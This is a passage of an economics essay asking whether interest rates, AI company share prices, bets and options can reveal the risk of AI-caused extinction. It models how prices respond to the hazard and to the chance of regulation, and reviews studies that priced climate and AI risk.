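Let p be the chance of that outcome before 2030. Yudkowsky gets $100 now and expects to repay $200 with probability 1 − p. If he is indifferent between a dollar now and a dollar later, he breaks even when 100 = 200 × (1 − p), or p = 50%. If early money is worth an extra r a year to him after inflation, then over thirteen years he breaks even when

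100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200 × (1 − p)

p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a repeat of the bet with Greg Colbourn. Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, again adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. The calculation for that bet rounds the remaining time, slightly under four years, up to four.

| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of extinction, 2017 bet | Break-even chance, 2026 bet |
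|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet doesn't show that he put the chance of extinction above 35% in 2017. An ordinary bank loan works the same way as the bet, since the borrower gets money now and won't have to repay it if humanity dies out first. Anyone who can borrow at a real rate below 5.5% therefore does better at the bank than with Caplan's 2017 offer, whatever they believe about AI. For instance, a $100 loan at 6% before inflation grows to $213 in thirteen years, while Caplan's $200 becomes $294 if inflation averages 3%. Caplan regards the bet as mainly a wager that real rates will stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky.

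Yudkowsky stipulated that the announcement of his bet should mention his wish to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets, since a win for Caplan means that humanity is still here. He apparently wasn't looking for a loan. Colbourn has accepted the equivalent of a loan at 19% or more a year after inflation. He said of an earlier bet on similar terms that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, and that his main motive was to show he was serious. The odds in such bets reflect publicity and access to credit as well as belief.

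The need for repayment limits the size of these bets. The pessimist benefits from the advance only if he spends it before the world ends, but the optimist wants him to keep enough in reserve to pay if he loses. If Colbourn had to put $500 in escrow to receive $250, he would have less to spend than before the bet. He considered securing larger bets with his house, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Without collateral, the optimist has to trust the pessimist, and strangers rarely trust each other with sums large enough to affect market prices.

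Caplan argues that people who truly expected doom would borrow massively to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. But they would gain less from this than he implies. For example, a woman plans to spend $80,000 a year for forty years, has the log utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed, and can move spending between years at no interest. She then comes to believe there is a 10% chance that everyone will die in five years. Her best plan is to spend about $87,700 a year until then and, if she survives, $78,900 a year afterwards. Switching to this plan benefits her as much as a raise of $50 a year. At a 50% chance, she would spend $142,000 a year at first and $71,000 later, and the switch would be worth a raise of about $3,000 a year.

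Real borrowing costs shrink the gains further, so a person could sincerely believe in a one-in-ten chance of extinction and still not bother to borrow. This weakens Caplan's inference about what pessimists believe. It also weakens the inference from interest rates, because the interest-rate formula assumes that people who fear extinction adjust their spending.

### The scarcity of informed money

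On the forum where Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their argument in 2023, several critics replied that investors who had studied the risk and traded on their conclusions had far too little capital to set prices. One argued that if investors with $1 trillion expected human-level AI soon and bought shares in chip, cloud and AI companies, they could buy only a small fraction of those industries, and a larger group of sceptics would sell to them as prices rose. The critic doubted that investors who expected human-level AI soon had even $1 trillion.

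In the Wolfers and Zitzewitz model, a price equals the average belief weighted by wealth, so a small group of experts has little effect on it. Suppose informed investors hold 1% of the money and put the chance of some survivable AI disaster at 50%, while everyone else puts it at 1%. A contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens then costs 1.5 cents. If bad news leads the informed investors to raise their estimate to 90%, the contract costs 1.9 cents.

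Investors have since put large sums into AI. Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that people in San Francisco were moving tens of billions of dollars because they believed something like another industrial revolution was close. But $50 billion, for example, is only 0.3% of the roughly $17 trillion in privately held Treasuries. Most of the money is also a bet on AI succeeding, and an investor can make a fortune from chipmakers without studying whether AI might kill people.

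The post's defenders answered that efficient prices require only that the best-informed traders keep trading until the price is right, not that everyone agrees. Prices can also move without heavy trading. If every bondholder reads the same convincing report, all of them lower the price they will accept, and bond prices fall without a single sale. Even private knowledge can spread this way, because an eager seller reveals that she may know something, and buyers lower their offers.

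An investor who sells because she fears AI will move the price only if the buyers think she knows something. A fund manager who regards fear of AI as a fad will treat her selling as a chance to buy cheaply, and his purchases will hold the price up. So the disagreement is ultimately about whether the investors with most of the money can recognise expertise about AI. Expertise about company earnings is easy to recognise because the forecasts are soon proved right or wrong, but nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

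Prices can also stay wrong when the facts are public. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* reports that PredictIt, an American betting site, gave Donald Trump about a 16% chance of becoming president after he had lost the 2020 election. Defenders of market prices point out that PredictIt capped each trader's stake, and that government bond markets are vastly larger and have no such caps. But the same mispricing occurred in uncapped crypto markets, according to one critic who profited from it. The winners there were paid within months and could bet more on the next mispriced contract, whereas someone who is right about a danger decades away has no similar way to build up capital.

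### Who profits from correcting interest rates

Chow and colleagues estimated that investors could make $1 trillion in the Treasury market if rates were badly wrong about AI. Another reply on the forum accepted their assumption that transformative AI would leave investors either dead or very rich, but argued that the profit would then arrive too late to matter. Its example was a machine that pays out $100 once. If the payment comes on a known, ordinary date with compensation for the wait, a patient investor will pay nearly $100 for the machine today. If it comes the day after transformative AI arrives, the money will be of no value to whoever owns the machine by then. Nobody will therefore buy the machine on the last day, so nobody should buy it the day before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so the machine is worthless now.

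A bet on rising rates has the same defect unless rates rise while there is still time to enjoy the winnings. For that to happen, other savers must become convinced of the danger well before the end, tens of millions of them according to the reply. As a rough check, consider the woman with the forty-year plan, who spends about $7,700 more a year after learning of a 10% chance of extinction. Ten million people like her would reduce saving by $77 billion a year, about a quarter of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion the world saves annually.

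Professional investors have little reason to research the risk of extinction. A reader of an appendix by Chow and colleagues noted that a fund's analysts earn their pay by finding shares that will beat other shares. No client pays them to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%, even though a client who knew the answer might decide to stop saving and spend.

The machine argument proves less than it seems to, because it assumes a known last day. Nobody knows the date, and investors may change their minds long before it. If in any given year a correction in rates is twice as likely as the end of the world, the correction comes first two times out of three. That cuts the expected profit by a third, before the cost of holding the position, but the bet is still worthwhile. If a correction is only a fifth as likely as the end, it comes first one time in six, and few funds would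 make the bet. The argument is therefore strong for an extinction that comes without warning, but weak for one that becomes obvious over several years.

Bets on interest rates can pay out soon enough for the bettor to use the money. Anyone who bet at the end of 2022 that the 30-year real yield would rise had a large gain by August 2026, though this doesn't show that fear of AI would have been enough to produce the gain.

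Borrowers don't have to wait for a correction. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who expect transformative AI soon should borrow while rates are low and spend the money immediately, for example on AI safety work. If extinction comes, they never repay, and if the work helps to prevent it, the benefit far exceeds the interest. This answers the objection that nobody can gain from a belief in doom. But it doesn't bring much money into the bond market, because lenders want income or collateral whatever the borrower's reasons.

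The economists also reply that investors make distant forecasts all the time. Any share's price depends on profits decades away, and Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the average payment from the stock market lies ten or twenty years in the future. If a company pays out 2% of its share price each year and its payouts grow steadily, the first ten years account for only 18% of the share's value. Counting share buybacks as well as dividends might raise the payout to 5% and the first decade's portion to 40%, but most of the value would still come from later years. Investors who can price shares should therefore be able to price thirty-year bonds too.

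Critics respond that investors mostly get feedback on relative prices. A fund that overestimates one soft-drink maker's sales finds out within a year, when that company's shares do worse than a competitor's. But if real rates are wrong, every asset price is wrong, as Chow and colleagues stress. They offer this as a sign of how much money is at stake. It also means that comparing one share with another won't expose a mistake about the long-term real rate.

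The evidence on growth is the best guide to who is right. Real rates tend to be higher where people expect more growth, so some investors are correcting rates for ordinary changes in growth, even without quick feedback. The claim that rates can't reflect long-term expectations is therefore too strong. But there is no comparable evidence for extinction, where investors have the least incentive to correct rates. So a low real rate is better evidence of what most investors believe than of whether a well-informed minority is frightened.

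### Disasters that leave survivors

Contracts on a catastrophe can pay out if it leaves people alive and exchanges working, so the argument that winnings would arrive when money no longer matters does not apply. Contract holders could also survive a permanent loss of human control and collect, provided the exchange could still establish what had happened and pay them.

Informed money is still scarce, and it may become scarcer over time. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* observes that people who overestimate the chance of a rare catastrophe gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until it happens. For example, if a disaster has a true chance of 2% a year, a fund that sells insurance against it at a price that assumes 1% has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a claim. If it does, it will look well run, attract capital and push the price of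 insurance down further. Weighting opinions by wealth, as markets do, is then harmful, because people who have merely been lucky can accumulate wealth for decades.

Hanson proposed a way for traders to profit from warning signs before a disaster. He imagined selling tickets to stay on a given date in either a refuge, built in a mine and stocked with years of supplies, or a matching resort. Some tickets would be valid only if a named event happened, such as a break in relations between the United States and Russia. Both ticket prices would rise with the chance of the event, but the refuge price would also rise with the chance that a disaster would follow in which the refuge saved lives. Comparing the two prices would separate the risk of such a disaster from the chance of the event. This could work for a pandemic or a nuclear war, but a refuge ticket is worth little against an AI that can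 find the mine or that acts without warning.

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* recommends contracts on near misses, such as laboratory accidents or conventional wars between nuclear powers. These recur, and people survive them, so optimists and pessimists both lose money when they are wrong. The equivalents for AI are contracts on smaller AI harms. Traders in those contracts can learn from their mistakes, but estimating the chance of extinction from the contracts' prices requires a theory of how smaller harms lead to extinction, which the prices don't supply.

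## The case that prices follow opinion about countermeasures, not the danger

Even if informed investors had enough money to set prices, AI companies' share prices could still be a poor gauge of how dangerous AI is. Shareholders would be alive to bear the losses from regulation, but none would survive extinction to be worse off financially. On this argument, AI share prices move when investors change their minds about whether anybody will deal with the danger and how much that will cost the companies, but hardly move when investors change their minds about the danger itself.

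The argument depends on distinguishing two probabilities. The hazard is the chance of catastrophe if nobody takes further countermeasures. Total risk is the chance of catastrophe after allowing for mitigation, meaning countermeasures that may still come, such as regulation, a pause or better safety methods. A 30% hazard that governments are 90% likely to remove gives a total risk of 3%, which is lower than the 5% total risk from a 5% hazard that nobody will address.

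Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* comes close to this view. It suggests that a pessimist's bets could pay off quickly if the public came to agree that AI "ought to be severely curtailed". In Marginal Revolution, Cowen advises cashing in puts at "intermediate points of great worry". That strategy also relies partly on other people's opinions, since worry can spread before anything has gone wrong.

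### A model of an AI share

In a simple model, a share makes one payment at some future date. It pays $1 if AI companies carry on undisturbed. With probability a, mitigation comes and works, which prevents extinction but costs the company a fraction c of its profits, so the share pays 1 − c. If mitigation doesn't come, AI causes sudden extinction with probability h, the hazard. A safe bond pays $1 if humanity survives. For simplicity, a dollar is assumed to be worth the same to investors in every future they survive.

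People survive with probability

a + (1 − a)(1 − h)

which is also the value of the bond. The share is worth a(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − h). Dividing the share's value by the bond's gives the share's price relative to a safe bond:

1 − ac / [a + (1 − a)(1 − h)]

Total risk is (1 − a)h. If mitigation would cost 40% of profits, the model gives these results:

| | Hazard | Chance of mitigation | Share price relative to bond | Total risk |
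|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 0.913 | 8% |
| Hazard triples | 30% | 20% | 0.895 | 24% |
| Mitigation becomes likelier | 10% | 50% | 0.789 | 5% |
| Mitigation becomes unlikely | 10% | 5% | 0.978 | 9.5% |
| Hazard and mitigation both rise | 30% | 50% | 0.765 | 15% |

When the hazard triples, the share loses 2% against the bond. It falls only because a greater danger makes it more likely that any survivors were saved by mitigation, and profits are lower in that case. When mitigation becomes more likely, the share loses 13.5%, even though people are safer. If a bill to regulate AI fails in committee, the share goes up even though total risk has risen.

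At the starting point, one percentage point on the chance of mitigation moves the relative price 5.6 times as much as one point on the hazard. In general the ratio is

(1 − h) / [a(1 − a)]

and c has dropped out of it, so cheaper mitigation shrinks both effects equally. With a hazard of 10%, the ratio never falls below 3.6. With a hazard of 80% it can fall to 0.8, so the argument is much weaker in a market where investors already think that unrestrained AI would probably kill them.

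The case also depends heavily on measuring the share against a bond. In dollars, the share falls from 84 cents to 68 when the hazard triples, but only to 75 when mitigation becomes likelier. Tripling the hazard also lowers the bond's price from 92 cents to 76, so fear of extinction would raise interest rates. If savers don't act on that fear, the share's dollar price doesn't depend on the hazard either and is proportional to 1 − ac.

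The model helps explain how people can fear AI and still own AI shares. The newsletter Slow Boring reports that investment advice from people worried about AI safety has been mostly bullish, including a tip to buy the chipmaker Nvidia. An investor who raises her estimate of h from 10% to 30% has almost no reason to prefer a bond to Nvidia, but she would have a good reason if she expected a worldwide pause.

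### Cheap mitigation and profitable mitigation

The 40% cost is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. If mitigation costs 5% of profits, the relative price is 0.989 at the starting point, 0.987 when the hazard triples and 0.974 when mitigation becomes more likely. These differences would all be lost in ordinary weekly price movements. If mitigation costs nothing, the relative price is 1 whatever investors believe about either probability, and AI share prices carry no information about the danger or the remedy.

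Mitigation might even raise profits. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow would keep competitors out, and customers might pay more for systems they trust. If mitigation added 20% to profits, the three figures would be 1.043, 1.053 and 1.105, so the share price would rise on news of regulation and, slightly, on news of danger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that Anthropic's stock jumped the morning its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more regulation of frontier AI. A rumour was also circulating then that unreleased AI research had broken a common form of encryption, so the jump may have had nothing to do with regulation.

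The cost of countermeasures probably differs between companies. A limit on computing power would hurt chipmakers, while a licensing scheme might protect an established AI laboratory. An observer therefore needs to know which countermeasure investors expect in order to interpret even the direction of a change in an AI company's share price.

### How the result depends on the catastrophe

The model has so far covered only sudden extinction. The next table adds two other catastrophes, again with a 40% cost. In the first, a survivable disaster, AI companies lose all their profits but bondholders collect as usual. In the second, a loss of control, the companies keep earning and paying their shareholders in full.

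| Kind of catastrophe | Starting point | Hazard triples | Mitigation becomes likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | 0.913 | 0.895 | 0.789 |
| Survivable disaster | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Permanent loss of control | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

In a loss of control of this kind, the hazard has no effect on the price. In a survivable disaster, however, shareholders are still alive to bear their losses, and tripling the hazard lowers the share price more than the prospect of mitigation does. Shareholders might even welcome mitigation, because in this version of the model a higher chance of it raises the share price whenever c is smaller than h, meaning that mitigation costs the company less than the expected cost of the danger. So the claim that prices follow countermeasures and not the danger is sound for extinction and for a profitable loss of control, but wrong, or at best half right,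 for a disaster that leaves most people alive.

### Prices that officials act on

The argument so far has assumed that the chance of mitigation doesn't depend on the share price. But officials watch prices, and some economists encourage them to. If officials treat a falling price as a warning and act on it, traders will allow for that action in advance, and the price may never fall.

Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, studied this problem for central banks. A central bank might change its policy whenever private forecasts of inflation, including those implicit in asset prices, leave its target of, say, 2%. If everybody expects the bank to succeed, the forecasts stay at 2% whatever is wrong with the economy, and the bank has nothing to respond to. Bernanke and Woodford showed that strict targeting of this kind is typically inconsistent with rational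 expectations equilibrium, in which people's forecasts are correct given how everybody, including the central bank, behaves. Looser rules based on forecasts are prone to having several equilibria, with nothing to determine which one occurs. They concluded that a central bank must ultimately rely on an explicit model of the economy.

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) works out the same difficulty for company shares. Its introductory example is a board that may dismiss a bad chief executive. A middling share price could mean that the executive is mediocre but not bad enough to dismiss, or that the executive is terrible and traders expect the board to act.

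A bank example shows how much the officials need to know for themselves. Suppose a supervisor can add $20 to the value of a bank by stepping in, and wants to do so only if the bank would otherwise be worth less than $60. Traders know what each bank is worth. A bank worth $50 will sell for $70, because traders expect the rescue. A healthy bank worth $70 will also sell for $70. To tell the two banks apart, the supervisor needs his own estimate of what each is worth without a rescue. Bond and colleagues' general condition implies that this estimate must be accurate to within $10, half the value of the rescue.

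If the supervisor knows only the price, he has to treat both banks alike. If he rescues any bank that sells for $70, the healthy one would be worth $90 and wouldn't sell for $70. If he leaves them alone, the sick one would be worth only $50. So no set of prices is consistent with how he wants to act. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers stop quoting prices. When the supervisor's information is good but not excellent, he may step in too often if he watches share prices and too rarely if he watches the price of debt.

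Proponents of this view cite some evidence from the prices of bank debt. DeYoung and colleagues found in 2001 that the debt of weaker American banks rose in price after unexpectedly poor examination ratings, presumably because investors expected supervisors to fix the problems. Other studies found that the price of a bank's debt was only weakly related to the bank's risk when the government was more likely to support the debt holders.

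Expected rescues may also discourage people from looking for signs of trouble. Bond and Goldstein (2009) show in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* that speculators may trade less on what they know if the government learns from the price. A trader who discovers that a bank is failing makes less from selling its shares if her selling prompts a rescue.

Applied to AI, this theory suggests that calm markets are less reassuring than people think, at least where mitigation would help the companies. If investors expect governments to step in before a survivable disaster ruins the industry, AI shares can stay high even when the danger is serious. A government that took the high prices as proof of safety and did nothing would be misreading them, because they were high partly because investors expected it to act.

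Most proposed mitigation, however, would probably cost AI companies money. Bond and colleagues found that prices stay informative when intervention hurts the security, as when a supervisor hurriedly sells a bank's assets to pay its depositors. Bad news lowers the price and the expected sale lowers it further, so each condition of the bank has a different price. AI share prices could reveal danger in this way only if the danger lowered them, and the hazard of extinction barely affects a share's price relative to a bond's.

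In the extinction case, an official who relied on the price could be led to act or not to act, regardless of the hazard. Suppose a regulator announces that she will impose the 40% measure if AI shares fall below 0.9 of their bond-relative value. If traders expect her to act, the shares drop to 0.6 and she acts, but if they expect her not to, the shares stay at 1 and she doesn't. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, whether the hazard is 1% or 50%.

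As a remedy, Bond and colleagues propose letting people trade a prediction contract that pays $1 if the official intervenes. The contract would be worth about $1 for the $50 bank and nothing for the $70 bank, so the two prices together would identify each bank. The same remedy works in principle for a survivable AI disaster. If the contract implies a 20% chance of mitigation, mitigation is known to cost 40% of profits, and the share trades at 0.84, then the hazard must be 10%.

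The remedy fails for extinction. The contract, like the share, is worthless to its owner if everybody dies, and its price relative to a bond is a / [a + (1 − a)(1 − h)]. The relative price of the share is then 1 minus c times the relative price of the contract. An observer can compare the two prices to work out what mitigation would cost, but learns nothing about the hazard from the comparison.

### Evidence from climate change

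No study has yet measured separately how share prices respond to the danger of an AI catastrophe and to the prospect of rules to prevent one. Economists have done this for climate change, where the danger is physical damage from floods, heat and storms, and the countermeasures are carbon taxes and similar measures.

Faccini, Matin and Skiadopoulos (2023), in *Dissecting climate risks*, collected about 34,000 Reuters articles from 2000 to 2018 that mentioned climate change or global warming. They sorted the text into 25 topics with a program that groups words by how often they occur together. They then picked four topics that concerned physical damage or government action and mattered to American investors: natural disasters, global warming, international summits and US climate policy. They used the amount of daily coverage of each topic as a separate measure of climate news.

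Every month they estimated how sensitive each American share had been to each kind of news over the previous three months. They formed an imaginary portfolio that bought the most sensitive tenth of shares and sold short the least sensitive tenth. If the risk behind the news carries a premium, the portfolio should earn a return that standard factors, such as company size, don't explain.

Only news about US climate policy produced a reliable return of this kind, between 0.46% and 0.96% a month depending on the statistical model. The results for natural disasters and global warming were indistinguishable from chance, and those for summits were significant in only some versions of the test. When Faccini and colleagues combined all climate articles, the effect disappeared, so a test that treats "AI risk" as a single topic could miss a real effect.

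The policy effect also appeared only after November 2012. Faccini and colleagues argue that this is because news about climate policy during Obama's second term and Trump's first mostly reassured investors that costly rules weren't coming. Shares that gained on such news would lose if the rules came after all, so investors wanted higher returns for holding them. To test this explanation, the researchers read 3,500 policy articles and marked whether each made government action more or less of a threat. Shares that did well when the threat grew earned lower returns after 2012, as the explanation predicts.

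The mitigation argument also predicts this pattern, but its explanation, that nobody would be left to collect a reward for bearing the risk, can't apply here because investors will survive a flood in Florida. Skiadopoulos, in *Investors do not care about physical climate risks*, offers four possible reasons. Investors may pay too little attention, may lack information about which companies are exposed, or may care only about the near future. Or physical climate change may not be a serious financial risk, in which case prices are right to leave it out. The study couldn't distinguish between these reasons, which matters because a calm market is good evidence of safety only if the last one is correct.

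Other studies do find that prices reflect physical danger. Faccini and colleagues note that Bernstein and colleagues (2019) and Giglio and colleagues (2021) found that coastal property prices reflect the risk of flooding from rising seas, while Baldauf and colleagues (2020) found little sign of this. Two more studies found that the risk of rising seas affects the prices of municipal bonds, especially those with a long time to run. However, the share prices of food companies don't seem to properly reflect the growing risk of drought.

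These results conflict less than they seem. The property studies test whether an exposed house is cheaper, while Faccini and colleagues test whether exposed shares earn a higher return. A danger can lower the price of particular assets without raising their returns if investors can spread their money and so don't mind the risk. Floods are also about the easiest hazard for a market to price. The house can't move, buyers can look up its height above the sea, and whoever owns it pays for the damage. Markets can evidently reflect a danger directly under those conditions, but few of them hold for an AI catastrophe.

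*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) applied much the same method to AI, using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk. Shen matched the topics in these articles to seven categories of harm from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Four categories matched well enough to test: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Only misinformation earned a reliable return, of 0.49% to 0.57% a month after standard adjustments.

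The label "misinformation" is misleading, because Shen built the measure from a single topic dominated by elections, government policy and regulation. Its peaks coincide with events such as the passage of the EU AI Act, a White House order on AI and voluntary safety commitments by technology companies. Shen concludes that the measure mostly tracks how clear AI policy is, and that investors want compensation for holding shares that do badly when policy is unclear.

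This resembles the climate result, but it is weaker evidence. Before adjustment, the difference in returns was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap in sensitivity between the most and least exposed fifths of shares shrank by about 95% in the month after Shen sorted them, so the portfolios had little lasting exposure to the news. If Shen's interpretation is right, investors also welcomed news of AI rules because it brought clarity, whereas the model's 40% cost would make such news bad for AI companies.

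Shen's study can't show that investors ignore catastrophic danger either. None of the topics matched the category for AI safety failures, so Shen never tested it.

### Why opinion about mitigation still counts

Defenders of market prices can accept most of this and still have a good reply. Someone deciding how worried to be about the future cares about total risk, which depends partly on the chance of mitigation. In the model, raising that chance from 20% to 50% cuts total risk by three-eighths whatever the hazard is, for example from 8% to 5% or from 24% to 15%. Investors who are good at predicting which laws will pass therefore know something about the danger people will face, even if they have no opinion on how AI might kill anyone. The reply does reverse the usual reading of a falling market, since a 13.5% drop in AI shares would be good news if it happened because governments had agreed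 on a treaty that worked.

Opinion about mitigation can also be indirect evidence of the hazard. Governments rarely impose expensive rules on a profitable industry without a reason, and officials may see test results and incident reports that investors don't. If investors expect rules because they expect frightening evidence to come out, the hazard and the chance of mitigation rise together, as in the last row of the first table. The share price then falls to 0.765 and total risk nearly doubles to 15%. If mitigation alone had become likelier, the share price would have fallen to 0.789, which is only 3% higher, but total risk would have been 5%, a third as large.

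News rarely helps separate these cases. Galloway's *Oppenheimer, Inc* (2026) describes a researcher's resignation, a market panic and calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI laboratories, all in the same week. Support for mitigation can also grow for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. In the model of *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a household that can't insure itself against being displaced by AI may rationally want to block the technology even when it is more likely to do good than harm. If voters feel that way, tougher rules become more likely and AI shares fall, even though nobody has learned anything about the risk of extinction.

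The reply also assumes that investors can judge whether mitigation would work. Suppose a rule that would cost companies 40% of their profits has a 50% chance of being passed. If the rule would do nothing for safety, the share price is 0.80 and total risk stays at 10%. If it would be effective, the share price is 0.789 and total risk falls to 5%. Investors have much more reason to study what a rule would cost the companies they own than to find out whether it would save lives.

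## Whether someone who fears AI should bet on a market fall

Cowen's mildest challenge to AI pessimists is his August 2026 advice to stay invested and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on far-out puts. They will have wasted some money on insurance if AI turns out well, but if it turns out badly, they can sell the puts during the frightening period he expects before the end.

This version avoids most of the usual objections to short selling. The buyer can't lose more than she pays, and she borrows nothing. She doesn't need to know when the trouble will come, because she can buy new puts as the old ones expire. Cowen adds, in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), that she doesn't need ten-year contracts. She also doesn't have to trust the market, because if it is bad at pricing rare, distant dangers, as some of his critics believe, puts against those dangers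 should be cheap. If the world ends without warning, she loses only savings she would never have spent.

Cowen listed ten common objections to betting on a market fall in Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) and called them "first-order wrong". One was that nobody needs money if the world is ending. Cowen answers in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that a pessimist could send the profits to Somalia and relieve suffering there for a few years. She could also donate them to AI safety research.

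Cowen misleadingly calls all this being "short the market". Suppose a woman has $1 million in shares and $10,000 in puts that will pay $20 for every dollar she spent. If the market halves, she loses $500,000 on the shares and collects $200,000 on the puts, which leaves $300,000 of her share loss uncovered. She is still betting on rising prices and has insured only part of that bet. Cowen cites the speculator Victor Niederhoffer's rule that an investor should never go net short, which means holding a portfolio that gains overall when prices fall. He says his own view is not very different.

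### What each position pays

The table compares five things the pessimist, who has ordinary savings, could do with some of that money. In a slow decline, people lose control of AI over several years, during which the economy may crash or boom. A volatility fund gains when investors expect larger price swings.

| Future | Short position in shares | Puts, renewed yearly | AI shares | Volatility fund | Spending more now |
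|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | Worthless | Worthless | Worthless | Worthless | Gains, because she enjoyed the money |
| Slow decline with a crash | Gains, if she can hold on until then | Gain, if the fall is steep | Lose | Gains briefly | Gains if the decline ends in extinction |
| Slow decline with a boom | Loses, with no limit | Lose their cost | Gain | Usually loses | Gains if her property rights don't last |
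| Heavy regulation | Gains, if AI shares drag the market down | Gain, if the fall is steep | Usually lose | Gains briefly | Costs her savings she will need |
| No catastrophe | Usually loses | Lose their cost | Gain if AI is profitable | Usually loses | Costs her savings she will need |

If AI causes a sudden extinction, the only responses that will have done someone who feared it any good are spending her money beforehand and making a bet paid in advance, like Caplan's. Shorts and puts make money only if prices fall while she is alive to collect, so investors have to become alarmed in time. Alarm on that scale may also persuade governments to act. A short seller is therefore betting partly that governments will prevent the catastrophe, and a pessimist who thinks nobody will ever act has one fewer way to profit.

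A pessimist has a small reason to short AI shares, because she should think mitigation is more likely in the futures she lives to see than an optimist does. Take the earlier model of an AI share, with a 20% chance of mitigation that costs the company 40% of its profits. Someone who puts the risk of sudden extinction without mitigation at 1% expects mitigation in about 20% of the futures with survivors. Someone who puts it at 50% expects mitigation in 33% of them, because half of the unmitigated futures have no survivors. The pessimist should therefore think AI shares are worth about 6% less, relative to bonds, than the optimist does. That difference is small for so large a disagreement about the danger, and a few years of fees for borrowing the shares could cancel the gain from shorting them.

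The same reasoning supports a suggestion from a rationalist forum that pessimists bet on protective policies, such as a moratorium on new data centres. With these numbers, the woman could pay up to 33 cents for a contract that the optimist thinks is worth 20. One reader objected that it isn't clear in which outcomes money would do the most good. Money might matter most if a decent policy narrowly passed or failed, and little if the policy were excellent or had no chance.

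### The price of a put

Consider a pessimist who gives extinction a 20% chance over the next ten years, spread evenly. That comes to about 2.2% a year, since 0.978^10 is roughly 0.80. She thinks half of the paths to extinction include a crash early enough for her to sell her puts, so the chance of such a crash is about 1.1% a year. If a one-year put pays $20 for each dollar it costs, the danger from AI returns

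0.011 × $20 ≈ $0.22

on every dollar she spends. If she follows Cowen's advice and buys $10,000 worth each year, she can expect to pay about $91,000 over the decade (less than $100,000, because the payments stop if the world ends) and to get back about $20,000 on account of AI.

Puts also pay in ordinary crashes, which many investors fear. Kotlikoff (2026), in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?*, warned on 1 November that AI was about to bring down the American stock market. He meant a collapse in share prices, not the end of humanity. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen 8% from its peak on 6 October. But sellers of puts already include the risk of ordinary crashes in the price, and they usually charge extra because they must pay out in a panic. If ordinary crashes return an average of 65 cents for each dollar spent on puts, AI raises the total to 87 cents, and the buyer still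 loses 13 cents.

With a smaller markup, the puts could be worth buying for someone with her beliefs. If ordinary crashes returned 85 cents per dollar spent, the extra 22 cents she expects because of AI would bring the total to $1.07. She would also have to believe that the sellers hadn't already included AI risk in the price, because any amount they had included would reduce her 22 cents.

At the higher markup, she should buy the puts only as insurance, accepting an average loss to have money when she needs it most. But if the market crashes because extinction is near, she may not need much extra money for herself. Suppose she has $500,000 in shares, meant to last 25 years at $20,000 a year. A crash halves their value, and the news convinces her that she has two years to live. She can now spend $125,000 a year. With log utility, the kind of caution assumed earlier, an extra dollar is worth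 only about a sixth of what it was worth to her before the crash, so the 22 cents are worth less than four.

The calculation so far leaves out crashes that don't end in extinction, either because governments respond or because the scare was exaggerated. The insurance is much more useful in these crashes because she survives to spend the money. Every additional 1% yearly chance of an AI scare severe enough to make the puts pay out adds 20 cents to the return. So Cowen's advice is better suited to someone who thinks serious scares are several times as likely as extinction than to someone who expects extinction to come first. It may also suit a donor who thinks safety research would be very short of money during a crash, provided there is still time for the research to help.

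### The cost of being early

A short seller has to stay solvent until prices fall. Brokers require a cushion of cash, and if the price rises too far they issue a margin call, which is a demand for more. For example, a broker might require an account to hold 130% of the cost of buying back the borrowed shares. A woman shorts $10,000 of shares and deposits $5,000 of her own, so the account holds $15,000. If the shares rise 15%, buying them back costs $11,500 and the requirement reaches $14,950. A slightly larger rise brings a margin call. If she can't pay, the broker closes her position, she loses about 30% of her deposit, and she gains nothing if the market crashes the following month. Strange Loop Canon raises this problem, quoting a saying it attributes to Keynes that a market can stay irrational for longer than an investor can stay solvent.

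Even a short seller with unlimited cash can lose if AI raises share prices before it frightens investors. Suppose a share index starts at 100, rises 25% a year for three years to 195, and then drops 40% to 117. Someone who shorted it at the start is still losing money after the crash. Someone who instead buys a one-year put each year, with a strike 30% below the index at the time, does better. The put bought at 195 has a strike of about 137, so it pays out when the index falls to 117.

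One-year puts can fail to pay out when the market falls slowly. If the index falls 15% a year for three years, it drops from 100 to 61, but it never falls 30% within the life of any one contract, so every put expires worthless. A short seller gains 39%. A three-year put bought at the start with a strike of 70 would have paid out, but it would have cost more than a one-year put and been useless in the boom-and-crash example. Cowen is right that someone who fears AI doesn't need to know the date, but she does need a view about how fast prices will fall.

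She could bet on volatility instead, which pays whether prices swing up or down. The usual measure in America is the VIX, an index of how much movement option prices imply over the next month. Nobody can buy the index, so volatility funds hold futures, which are contracts tied to its later value. In calm periods, later-dated contracts usually cost more than the current index level, and they lose that premium as they approach expiry. The fund then sells them and buys new ones at the higher price. One fund of medium-term VIX futures lost about 90% of its value in around five years. At that rate, a buyer who is three years early has about a quarter of her money left, so the fund must quadruple for her to break even.

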